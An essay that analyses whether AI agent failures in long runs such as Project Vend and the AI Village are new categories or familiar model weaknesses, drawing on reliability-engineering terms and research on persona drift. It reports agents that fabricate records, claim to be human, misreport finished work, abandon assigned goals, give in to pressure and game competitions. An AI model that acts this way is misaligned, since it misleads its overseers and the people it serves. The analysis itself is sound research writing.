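# Whether the failures of AI agents in open-world runs are new categories or familiar model weaknesses

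## The long agent runs and the two readings of their failures

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls in a loop, with access to tools, so that it can act over many steps towards a goal. Since early 2025, companies and research groups have carried out open-world runs, in which they leave agents running for weeks or months among real people, services or money, with no fixed list of tasks or outcomes. The agents have made many ordinary mistakes, such as pricing goods below cost and emailing addresses that do not exist. They have also behaved in stranger ways, such as claiming to be human, basing plans on things that never existed, and dropping the goals that people had given them.

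On the distinctive reading, the stranger failures are specific to long runs and need their own categories. On the familiar-weakness reading, they are faults that language models already show in short chats. The difference matters for testing, because a developer can look for a familiar weakness with short, cheap tests, but a failure that takes weeks to develop will only appear in a run that lasts weeks.

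### How a long-running agent works

A language model takes in text, and often images, and outputs text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and memory system around the model. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest kind of agent as a loop in which the model repeatedly calls tools, guided by the task and by what happened in earlier rounds.

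The FAQ of the AI Village, a public project in which a group of agents pursues open-ended goals, describes one turn of such a loop. A server sends the model a prompt that describes its situation and lists its tools. The model replies in a set format with one action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a message to the group chat. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot of the agent's computer and adds it to the next prompt. The loop can run for a very long time. *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a page of running totals for that agent kept by the project's non-profit publisher, AI Digest, lists 358,414 computer actions over 2,038 active hours.

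The record of a long run overflows the model's context window, which is the text it can take into account at one step, so each scaffold needs a way to keep what matters. Backlund and Petersson passed their model the latest 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and gave it a scratchpad and two databases for anything older. In the Village, the scaffold prompts an agent after every 40 actions to write down whatever it should keep. The agent then starts a new session with those notes in its prompt. When the notes grow too long, the agent shortens them.

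A long run therefore depends on text for its continuity, because nothing that happens in the run changes the model and each call starts from whatever the scaffold puts in the prompt. An error in a note becomes a premise in every later prompt that contains the note. The agent also loses track of anything missing from its notes, unless something in its environment brings it up again. The Village's FAQ mentions agents that stop recording that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again.

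Summaries also lose doubts, not just facts. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer. She found that within a session, agents often catch a mismatch between what they report and what they did, because they can still check the action log. After several rounds of summary, only the conclusion remains. A note may record that an issue is resolved but omit the doubts that should have stayed with it.

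### Four weaknesses known from ordinary chat

The familiar-weakness reading draws on four faults that users of chatbots meet in single conversations:

- Hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. A user asks for court rulings on a point of law, and the chatbot cites a case that no court ever heard.
- Sycophancy is agreeing with or giving in to others when the facts or the task call for the opposite. A user disputes a correct sum, and the chatbot apologises and adopts the wrong figure.
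- Long-context degradation is worse use of information as the text in the context window grows. A chatbot that finds a clause at once in a two-page letter overlooks the same clause in a 300-page contract.
- Weak instruction following is failure to obey an instruction that the model has received. A user asks for one sentence and gets four paragraphs.

In a long run, it can be hard to tell whether an agent made poor use of its context or lost part of it. Suppose an agent breaks a rule that its operator set two weeks earlier. The rule may still be in the prompt, in which case the agent gave it too little weight, perhaps because so much other text surrounded it. Or the rule may have dropped out of the agent's notes altogether. Long-context degradation doesn't explain the second case very well, since the model no longer has the text.

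Vending-Bench includes a small direct test of the third weakness. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse. The result is suggestive at best, because each setting had only five runs and scores varied widely between them.

### Four studies of long runs

Vending-Bench, from February 2025, is a simulation rather than an open-world run, but it is the forerunner of one. It comes from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. An agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Another model writes the suppliers' emails, a demand formula determines sales, and a second agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which takes five to ten hours of real time, and the score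 is the agent's net worth at the end. Each model runs the same task five times, repetition that the other three studies mostly lack.

Andon Labs then tested the idea in a real shop with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small refrigerator and some baskets of goods in the company's San Francisco office. The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom immediately tried to make it misbehave. The setting was only partly real, because the email tool reached nobody outside the experiment and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this apparent to the agent. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) covers a second phase with the newer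 Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, better tools, additional agents and shops in New York and London.

The AI Village has run on weekdays since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in the group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews April to December 2025, when the team set 16 goals for 19 models. The goals included raising money for charity, organising an event and selling merchandise, and each took between 20 and 80 hours. In the early months, viewers could write to the agents in the chat, but the team later removed their access. It now also vets the messages that agents want to send to strangers.

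The project has kept growing. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (June 2026) counted 15 agents and 435 days of running, while Kozobarich gives 27 agents, active for eight hours a day. The team now collects more transcripts than it can study, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for outsiders to analyze the data.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied a shorter and more hostile run in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 they set up six agents, four on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, with email, a chat server, persistent files and unrestricted command-line access to their machines. The agents could rewrite the files that held their memory and even their operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to break them. The run was long in that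 the agents' state persisted, but much less so in terms of unattended work, because people initiated most of the agents' actions.

None of the three open-world studies measures how often any behavior occurs. Tekofsky calls the Village an existence proof, and Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that certain vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one clear case. The Village team also runs a single copy of each model with a single accumulated memory, so it cannot easily tell whether a behavior is typical of the model or specific to that agent.

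### The three disputed failures

Identity confusion occurs when an agent acts on a false view of what or who it is. Claudius, for example, told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An invented narrative is a false account of events or resources that an agent maintains and acts on over many steps. In the Village, OpenAI's model o3 made up the existence of a 93-person contact list, and the agents lost more than eight hours to it. Goal abandonment occurs when an agent stops pursuing its assigned goal though nobody has withdrawn it, as when o3 and its successor GPT-5 set the Village's goals aside and worked on spreadsheets for weeks.

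### The case for familiar weaknesses

Every action in a long run comes from a call to the same model that answers questions in chat. If that model makes up facts in chat, it will presumably also make them up on the ninth day of a run, and some of them will end up in its notes. On this reading, the contact list is a hallucination that entered a shared record, and the weeks of spreadsheets result from weak instruction following, with nobody there to repeat the instruction.

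The shop's finances are the best worked example. Claudius gave discount codes to employees who pressed for them, let others use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff, it praised the point and said it would end the codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic speculated that Claudius gave needless discounts because the model's training as a helpful assistant had left it too ready to grant requests, which amounts to sycophancy, although the company did not use that word. After the second phase, Anthropic suspected the same cause behind many of the remaining problems.

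The events in between give the diagnosis some support. Anthropic had added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic noted that it shared many of the same blind spots. Better prompts, and a rule that the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them, helped more than the executive did. The leniency looks like a property of the model, since it reappeared in a second copy with a different role, and it does not seem to call for a new category if better prompts can restrain it.

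Helpfulness explains why Claudius gave a discount to whoever asked, but it doesn't explain as clearly why the agent started offering discounts again after announcing that it would stop. Anthropic separately listed learning and memory among the substantial challenges of the first phase.

Better models also seem to avoid some of these failures. According to Tekofsky, o3 had a habit of abandoning its goals and inventing resources such as a phone or a budget, but GPT-5.2 had shown neither habit. This fits the familiar-weakness reading but does not rule out the other, because a more capable model could also avoid failures that are specific to long runs.

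### The case for a distinct kind of failure

Shapira and colleagues make the firmest case for the opposing view. They write that the failures they documented are "not just the well-known weaknesses of language models in isolation" but appear once a model has tools, persistent memory, several people to answer to and authority delegated by an owner. They argue that a reader can reject a chatbot's wrong text, whereas an agent that wrongly reports a task as done creates a false record of a system's state, which people and programs then act on.

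Memory strengthens the argument because it gives an agent a history that the bare model does not have. During one Village goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro logged repeated interface errors in its notes, which led it to expect that the next misclick would also be a system bug. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of the model would have developed the same pattern, but does not answer the question. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that by 2026, after more than 1,427 hours of running, the agent had written a manifesto with "irrefutable proof" of a hostile adversary in its system. In June 2026 it retracted the theory, after other agents had persuaded it and its own network tests had contradicted the theory, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). If a fresh copy would not have written the manifesto, a description of the model's general weaknesses leaves out a large part of the cause.

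Agents of Chaos covers failures that arise when a model is combined with autonomy, memory and communication, and by design leaves out generic weaknesses such as hallucination in isolation. Its cases therefore cannot show what share of the failures in long runs comes from familiar model weaknesses.

### Authors who hold parts of both

Almost no one who has watched these runs closely defends either reading for every failure. Anthropic attributed the shop's discounts to the model's training and thought most of the shop's failures had clear paths to improvement. But it wrote that it did not understand what had triggered the confusion in the blazer episode, which it took as a sign of how unpredictable models are in long-context settings. Shapira and colleagues stress the agentic setting, yet they suggest that training for helpfulness and responsiveness to distress allowed one researcher to extract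 ever larger concessions from an agent, which is close to Anthropic's explanation of the discounts. Kozobarich expects better models to remove some of the most basic failures, but holds that many others arise from the group and not from any single agent.

Tekofsky's review contains both positions. She writes that the fabricated partnerships with charities, the unsolicited emails and the gamed competitions of 2025 could all have been foreseen, although their severity and exact form were hard to predict. She also writes that deployments with several agents "can create new failure modes", and gives the example of hallucinations that spread through sycophantic agreement. Hallucination and sycophancy are both familiar weaknesses, so whether their combination is new depends on how one defines a new category.

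## What would make an agent failure a new category

Calling a failure "new" may mean that nobody has seen it before, that nobody knew its cause, or only that it now happens more often. Reliability engineers distinguish such claims by separating what goes wrong inside a system from what its users see.

Suppose an agent runs a small office shop. On day 3 it searches for a supplier of loose tea, finds none, and writes in its notes that Brindlemoor Teas, a firm that does not exist, sells it at $4 a packet. On day 12 the tea runs low, so the agent reads its notes, emails Brindlemoor Teas an order for 150 packets and tells customers that tea will arrive on Friday. Nobody replies, and the agent sends the order again.

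### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that apply to computing systems of any size. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it and produces an error. That error may never cause a failure, because the system may not use that part of its state or may overwrite it first.

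In the shop, the fault is the model's tendency to fill a gap with a plausible name, and the search for tea activates it. The error is the false line in the notes, which goes undetected for nine days. The failure occurs on day 12, when the agent orders goods from a supplier that does not exist. If the agent had shortened its notes on day 8 and dropped the line, the error would not have led to a failure.

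The chain repeats at every boundary inside a system, because when one component fails, its failure is a fault in whatever relies on it. The model had already failed on day 3, when it output a false sentence, but for the agent as a whole that sentence was only a fault. The two readings of agent failures often rest on different boundaries. In this case, it is correct to describe either a hallucination by the model or, looking at the whole shop, an agent acting on a false belief for more than a week.

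The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) gives hardware engineers a similar vocabulary for military equipment. A failure mode is the way a failure appears to an observer. Its cause is the defect or process behind it, and its effect is the consequence, which analysts record for the part, the next level up and the whole system. In the tea example, the mode is an order to a firm that does not exist, and the cause is the invented name. The effects include an unanswered email, an empty shelf and lost sales. The standard excludes software, so only its vocabulary applies to agents. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly separates fault types, symptoms and root causes in agents, with a taxonomy for each.

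A new failure mode can have an old cause, so finding an old cause doesn't settle whether a failure deserves its own category. Avižienis and colleagues describe software aging, in which error conditions build up until a program slows down or stops. Suppose a common programming mistake keeps a program from releasing a little memory after each request. A ten-minute test shows nothing wrong, but the server crashes after three weeks. Engineers still find it useful to name the build-up because it needs its own tests and remedies, such as restarting the program on a schedule.

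### Four senses of "new"

With these distinctions, "new" can mean four things:

- A new symptom is a failure mode that nobody observed in shorter or simpler uses of the model.
- A new cause is a fault or process that is absent from those uses.
- A new combination is a set of known causes that together produce a failure none of them would produce alone.
- A new rate or severity means that a known failure happens more often per step, or does more harm when it happens.

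The tea order is a new symptom, since a chatbot with no email tool can't order tea from anyone. But failures easily count as new in this sense, because every new tool brings new symptoms. An agent that controls the heating, for example, can overheat the office.

The order is much harder to count as a new cause. The invented name does not qualify, because chatbots invent names too. But suppose a fresh copy of the model, with no history in the shop, would treat one unanswered email as suspicious. The shop's agent does not, because its real suppliers have often taken days to answer and its notes now include an instruction to expect silence. In that case the run has produced the habit, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro came to expect system bugs after logging many interface errors. A sceptic could still reply that the run has only produced unusual notes, which the model follows as it would any other text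 in its prompt.

The order could also be a new combination. The model invents a firm, the note omits any sign of doubt, a second agent approves the order without checking, and no person reads the email. If any one of these had not happened, the shop would probably have found the mistake sooner. Avižienis and colleagues observe that later examination often traces system failures to several coexisting faults. By that standard a combination is ordinary, and it needs its own category only if people who know the parts still can't predict how the whole will behave.

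The same error can be more severe when an agent makes it. A chatbot that invents a supplier wastes a minute of its user's time, whereas the agent has left a shelf empty and broken promises to customers. The rate could also change. If the model invented a supplier in one search out of 200 on day 1 but one out of 20 by day 30, a known failure would have become ten times as frequent. Reliability engineers take such changes seriously even when the failure is old. Avižienis and colleagues have a separate term, dependability failure, for when a system's service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

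### What each reading asserts

Supporters of the familiar-weakness reading accept that agents can show new symptoms and do greater harm, but they see no new causes. They also accept that weaknesses combine, but argue that the combination doesn't need a separate category because a developer who tests for each weakness has tested for its parts. If the failure rate per step rises during a run, they have to explain the rise by a known weakness, such as long-context degradation.

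The view that agent failures are a new category has two versions. In the stronger one, the failures have a new cause, some process that occurs only in long runs. In the weaker and more common one, the combination is new. Shapira and colleagues hold the weaker version, and Tekofsky's remark about "new failure modes" in groups of agents also fits it. But engineers use "mode" to mean only what someone observes, so a person who attributes the failures to familiar model weaknesses could accept her remark too.

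Most of the real disagreement is therefore about combinations, and about whether failures become more likely as a run goes on. Five tests bear on it:

1. Does the failure occur in short runs?
2. Does its rate rise with length by more than simple accumulation would produce?
3. Does a remedy for the known weakness remove it?
4. Do models' scores on the known weakness predict how often they fail in this way?
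5. Does the known label let anyone say in advance when the failure will happen?

### Short runs and long ones

If a failure turns up in ten-step runs, it does not need weeks to develop, and the stronger version of the distinctive reading is wrong about it. A failure's absence from short runs is weaker evidence that it needs long ones, because it may just be rare. Suppose an agent invents a supplier once in 5,000 steps on average. A hundred runs of 20 steps total only 2,000 steps, so they would miss the failure about two times in three.

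Short runs may also lack the conditions that trigger some failures. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive when nobody can activate it systematically. They write that most faults left in large, complex software are elusive, because activating them takes a rare combination of internal state and outside requests.

A better version of the test starts a short run from the state a long run reached. A researcher could load the shop agent's notes from day 11 into a fresh agent, tell it that the tea is low, and compare it with an agent whose notes are empty. If only the agent with the old notes orders from Brindlemoor Teas, the notes caused the failure, not the length of the run. Researchers could then study the failure in minutes, even though the notes took eleven days to produce.

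The second test needs a baseline, because a longer run offers more opportunities to fail even if the chance of failure at each step never changes. A higher share of failures among longer runs therefore doesn't show by itself that anything changes during a run. The test should instead track the hazard rate, which is the chance of a run-ending failure at the next step, given none so far. A rising hazard rate is evidence that something changes during the run, but it doesn't identify the cause. The rate would rise if the agent accumulated false notes, but also if its context window filled up, which is a familiar problem. A flat hazard rate doesn't rule out a new cause, since that cause could have the same small probability of ending the run at every step.

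### Remedies

When a remedy aimed at one weakness removes a failure, that weakness was probably a necessary part of the cause, but many remedies would work against almost any cause. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fault removal, which reduces the number of faults, from fault tolerance, which keeps faults from causing failures. A rule that the agent must confirm a supplier's existence before ordering is fault tolerance. It would block the tea order whether the name came from a hallucination, a garbled summary or a customer's prank. The price checks that helped Claudius are also fault tolerance, so we can infer little from their success about why its quotes had been wrong.

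A more informative experiment would change one weakness and leave everything else alone, for example by training the same model to invent fewer facts and running it in the same scaffold. Even if the failure then disappeared, it could still have come from a new combination, because removing any necessary part would prevent the failure.

A failed remedy is also hard to interpret, because one label can cover errors that need different remedies. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) divide confident wrong answers into two types. A semantic illusion disappears under at least one change to the question's wording, the instructions or the sampling settings that adds no information. A confabulation persists through all such changes. The team re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods on two language models and found that attempts to correct answers worked far better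 on semantic illusions than on confabulations. An agent failure that persists after a standard hallucination remedy may therefore still be a hallucination, specifically a confabulation.

Their procedure would take little effort to apply to the tea order. The labels stabilised after about ten rewordings, so a researcher could ask the model in ten ways whether Brindlemoor Teas exists. If some wordings produced the right answer, a prompt to double-check might be enough. The result would still depend on which rewordings the researcher tried. As Kim and colleagues note, further rewordings can turn an apparent confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse.

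*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that letting a model look up documents greatly reduces false answers to factual questions but barely helps an agent navigating a website, where the truth depends on how the site responds. This position paper argues from mechanisms and does not measure long runs, but it gives a reason not to expect remedies that work in chat to work for agents.

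### Scores across models, and why a better model proves little

The fourth test compares models. A researcher could run 20 models in the same shop, count each model's orders to nonexistent firms, and separately measure how often each one invents facts in short question sets. If the models that placed the most such orders also invented the most facts, that would support classifying the orders as a familiar weakness.

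General ability confounds the comparison. Stronger models tend to do better on most things, so almost any two failure rates are likely to correlate across a mixed group of models. Comparing models of similar overall ability that hallucinate at different rates is more informative. The AI Village has only one copy of each model, which makes it too small for this.

The researcher's choice of score also matters. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can become more faithful when it summarises documents but less accurate about facts, because the two benchmarks compare its output with different sources of truth. For the tea order, the relevant score might be how accurately the model summarises its own notes, which a quiz on world knowledge could fail to measure at all. A weak correlation may therefore only mean that the researcher picked the wrong benchmark.

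General ability also makes a failure's disappearance in a better model weak evidence. GPT-5.2, which did not share o3's tendency to invent resources, may well hallucinate less, follow instructions better and handle longer text all at once. Developers often change the scaffold at the same time, as they did in the second phase of Project Vend. Any of these changes could remove a failure, whether it is a new category or a familiar weakness.

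If a failure disappears when the model improves, that is only weak evidence that it was a familiar weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a better model no longer failing is 90% if the familiar-weakness reading is right and 70% if the distinctive reading is right. Someone who began at even odds and then saw the failure disappear should be only about 56% confident in the familiar-weakness reading. Uneven progress would be far more informative. If a new model hallucinated half as often in short tests but invented suppliers in long runs as often as before, the familiar-weakness reading would be hard to defend.

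### Prediction

The fifth test is whether the label would have helped anyone anticipate the failure. "Hallucination" correctly describes the tea order in hindsight, but a useful label should also narrow down the conditions in which such failures occur. It might, for instance, support the claim that false names become more likely when an agent has searched for something and found nothing. The label needn't predict the exact day, since nobody can forecast individual hallucinations in chat either.

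*Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974), a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that not every science must reduce to physics. Each exchange of money is a physical event, but some exchanges use wampum, some use dollar bills and some use a signature on a cheque. These events have nothing interesting in common as physics, so a law of economics about monetary exchange has no neat physical translation. Economics therefore needs its own categories, even though every exchange obeys the laws of physics.

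Even though one model produces both chat answers and agent actions, by Fodor's reasoning the categories for single answers may not be the best ones for predicting what an agent does over nine days. Separate categories are therefore possible, but anyone who proposes one still has to find a generalisation about long runs that the old labels miss. That generalisation can have exceptions, because Fodor expects laws above the level of physics to have them.

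Philosophers still dispute the argument, but the tests don't depend on who is right. Sober criticises it in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*. In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock defends the view that a proper scientific category can have members with very different physical makeups.

### Labels that fit everything

"Hallucination" in its broadest sense covers Claudius's blazer, the 93-person contact list, the tea order and almost any other failure in which an agent believes something untrue. If the word is used that way, such failures would be familiar weaknesses by definition, and no result from a long run could count as evidence that they are new.

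Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews an earlier audit of 103 publications, which also found that the definition drifted. It also reviews a philosophical objection to the word itself, which is that a model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything.

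Liu and colleagues accept a broad definition of hallucination but make it precise. An output is a hallucination if it contains or implies at least one claim that is false according to a stated reference, such as a document, a database or the current state of a web page. The definition covers actions, so an agent that tries to click a Submit button on a page that offers only Confirm Payment and Cancel has hallucinated a button. By the same standard, each email to Brindlemoor Teas is a hallucination.

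This definition of hallucination excludes two other kinds of error. In both, the agent's beliefs are correct, but in a planning error it chooses the wrong action, and in an instruction-following error it ignores the goal. An agent that knows its assigned goal but works on spreadsheets instead is therefore not hallucinating. Identity confusion and invented narratives still count as hallucination under this definition, but goal abandonment mostly does not.

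A broad label is fine for sorting incidents but risky to reason from. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and test results for one can't be assumed to hold for the other. The division between semantic illusions and confabulations suggests that "hallucination" also covers different kinds of failure, even within chat, and false notes in an agent's memory may differ from both. Calling the tea order a hallucination explains it only to the extent that the label passes the tests on remedies, scores and prediction.

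### Names for vivid incidents

The opposite mistake is to invent a category for every memorable story. Someone could call the blazer episode "phantom embodiment" and the tea order "ghost procurement", and each name would fit its incident. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues complained about the "continuing and unnecessarily confusing introduction of purportedly 'new' concepts" in their own field.

A new name for an agent failure should cover cases beyond the one that inspired it, and it should let people who learn it predict or prevent something they would have missed with the old labels. A description can be true and still be useless to science. Fodor's example is that many events consist of something being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no law applies to them because of that.

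"Ghost procurement", in which an agent places orders with nonexistent firms, would be a new category of failure if these orders became more common each time the agent rewrote its notes and no short test of hallucination predicted the increase. If agents placed such orders just as often in ten-step runs, and hallucination scores predicted how often, it would be ordinary hallucination under a new name. A single incident in a single shop is not enough evidence to decide which is true.

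## Identity confusion: agents that take themselves for someone else

Anthropic published part of the agent's prompt and the order of events in the blazer episode, so readers can check some of the explanations for the episode.

### Two days in the office shop

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent answered irritably and threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, in person to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. Anthropic writes that the agent then seemed to slip into playing a real human.

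The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, in the blazer and tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. The agent responded with alarm and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. At some point it worked out that the date was 1 April. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, it learned there that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

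The agent had panicked when employees told it the truth that morning. It recovered a correct view of itself only after another invention, a false note that gave it a reason for having been wrong. Anthropic says it does not know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered, and it declines to conclude from one example that agents will often have such crises.

### What might have set it off

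The prompt may have encouraged the agent to think of itself as a person. The developers began it by calling the agent the owner of a vending machine, and they gave the agent a name, an email address and a "home office", all of which a human shopkeeper would have. But they also told the agent that it was digital and that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for it. So when the agent claimed to have a body, it contradicted information that was presumably in its context window throughout.

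The developers had also told the agent that it was communicating by email, but its messages went through Slack. Anthropic cites this as an example of the somewhat deceptive features the agent discovered in its setup. An agent that finds one false statement in its instructions might trust the rest less, including the statement that it is digital.

As far as Anthropic reports, the home office and the disguised Slack channel were in place for the whole month. They could have made the confusion more likely, but they don't explain why it began on 31 March.

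Models learn from a great deal of text in which people behave oddly on 1 April, so the date could have prompted the agent to act out a prank and then stop. Anthropic describes only one such episode in about a month, and it would be quite a coincidence if it fell on April Fool's Day by chance. But Sarah appeared on the afternoon of 31 March, and the story about Evergreen Terrace came that night. On a clock set to Coordinated Universal Time, 1 April would have begun at 5 p.m. in San Francisco, closer to when the episode started, but Anthropic does not say what clock the agent saw. Alarmed emails to security would also be a strange way to play a joke. Anthropic maintains that no part of the episode was an April Fool's joke, and describes the date as the agent's way out of the confusion.

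The length of the run could also have contributed. Several weeks of notes about suppliers, customers and deliveries look much like a shopkeeper's diary, and humans wrote most of the diaries like this in a model's training data. A fresh agent with the same prompt would have had fewer such notes in its context.

One episode is not enough to tell these explanations apart. An experimenter would have to restart the agent from its state on 31 March in 16 versions of the shop, to cover every combination of keeping or removing the home office, the disguised Slack channel, the April date and the long notes. Each version would need many repetitions, because the confusion occurred only once in a month in the original shop.

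### Why a model would claim to be human at all

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. They then train it to respond as one character, a helpful AI assistant. This later stage, called post-training, makes the assistant the default, but the model can still write as other characters. If the text so far is a shopkeeper's correspondence and a customer asks about a delivery, an obvious continuation is a reply from the shopkeeper promising to bring it over.

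Similar mistakes happen in ordinary chat. One user of OpenAI's o3 reported that the model spent 36 seconds on some documents and then claimed to have needed a whole weekend to read them. The model may have filled in the details of a human worker, since a person with the same task might truthfully have said this. The claim is unlikely to have been an attempt to please, because users don't generally want a slower assistant.

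Agents in the AI Village made a comparable mistake in early 2025. According to Tekofsky, they occasionally took themselves for humans and planned events and experiments that they would attend in person. People who write about organising an event usually intend to go to it, so an agent that continues in their style will plan to go too. Tekofsky does not say how many of these plans there were or whether they came early or late in a run, so we can infer little from them about the effect of run length.

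### Persona drift and the assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this process inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. The team told the models to play 275 characters, among them an editor, a jester and a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions as each one. For each character, they averaged the activations from the responses in which the model had taken on the role. They also recorded the models' ordinary answers to the same questions.

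The assistant axis is the difference between two averages:

v = (average activations as the default assistant) − (average activations across the fully played characters)

A response's position on the axis is the inner product ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the response's activations and v is the axis direction. A high value means the model is responding much as it does when it is the assistant. The direction does not seem to be an artefact of this definition. When the team searched for the direction along which the characters differed most, they found a similar one in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were towards one end, and ghosts, hermits and bards were towards the other. The default assistant was almost at one end.

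The team then added or subtracted multiples of v while the models were writing, a technique called steering. Qwen, told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, normally answered that it was a language model from Alibaba. When the team steered it away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. These biographies closely resemble Claudius's claimed visit to Evergreen Terrace, and each appeared within a single reply.

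Of the three models, Qwen was the most likely to take on a human identity, Gemma more often took on nonhuman ones, and Llama took on both about equally often. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering shows what a model does when researchers interfere with it, but not whether the same thing happens without interference. To find out, the team simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four kinds of topic, with another language model as the user. The models stayed near the assistant end throughout conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. The team calls this movement persona drift.

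They also found that a user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next response fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. So a model's position depended mostly on what the user had just written, and much less on where the model had been. Earlier turns still have an indirect effect, because they influence what the user writes next.

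This is evidence against length as the main cause of drift, at least within 15 turns. It also makes the shop episode harder to explain, because ordering stock and quoting prices resemble the practical tasks that kept the models steady, and nobody was asking Claudius about its inner life when it invented Sarah. Messages that press a model to reflect on itself did cause drift, so the employees' objections on the morning of 1 April may have prolonged the confusion, though they cannot have started it.

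The shop's second phase is a closer match. Claudius and its chief executive, Seymour Cash, sometimes talked all night about "eternal transcendence". Left to chat freely, the two agents had strayed far from selling snacks, and their style resembled the mystical prose that strong steering produced. Anthropic eventually curbed these conversations with more forceful prompts. But Lu and colleagues did not test any Claude model, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

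Lu and colleagues' work on base models, which have not gone through post-training, may explain why Claudius remained so obliging. When the team steered two such models towards the assistant end, they more often completed sentences like "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant character inherits mainly from helpful human characters, and that the association with being an AI comes later. If so, a model could stop identifying as an AI and still act as a helpful professional, as Claudius did when it took itself for a person in a blazer and was still happy to deliver the orders.

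### Holding a model in character

Lu and colleagues also developed a remedy, activation capping, which intervenes only when a response falls too low on the axis. At each token, and at several layers, it replaces the activations h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 10 and v has length 1. For a response at 12, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. For a response at 7, the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the response back to 10. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their original role-playing data, which is roughly where the average assistant response lies.

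Capping reduced harmful responses from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that use role-play to extract harmful answers. It did not lower the models' overall performance on four tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

Capping also worked in some longer conversations. In a summary of the research, Anthropic describes one in which Llama gradually took on the role of romantic companion to a simulated user in emotional distress. When the user hinted at self-harm, the model responded with enthusiasm. The researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, and the model no longer behaved this way.

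A model that comes to present itself as someone's partner during a chat has much in common with one that comes to present itself as a shopkeeper. Both keep up a false identity over several turns and act on what it implies. This can happen in a chat without notes, tools or weeks of work, but a user has to draw the model into the role. Claudius seems to have taken on its false identity without a user drawing it in.

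### The agent that found a twin

Shapira and colleagues describe a different kind of confusion. A researcher asked Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5, to compare notes with another agent, Flux, on Discord. Flux saw its own earlier messages in the channel, marked with its user ID, and thought a second Flux had written them. It decided that it and the second Flux were one agent in two sessions, or two copies of the same workspace, and started posting its source code in the channel so that they could compare. Ash correctly recognized that Flux was reading its own messages but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux corrected the mistake by itself and ended the conversation.

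Shapira and colleagues consider this failure unique to communication among agents, which they say creates situations that "have no single-agent analog".

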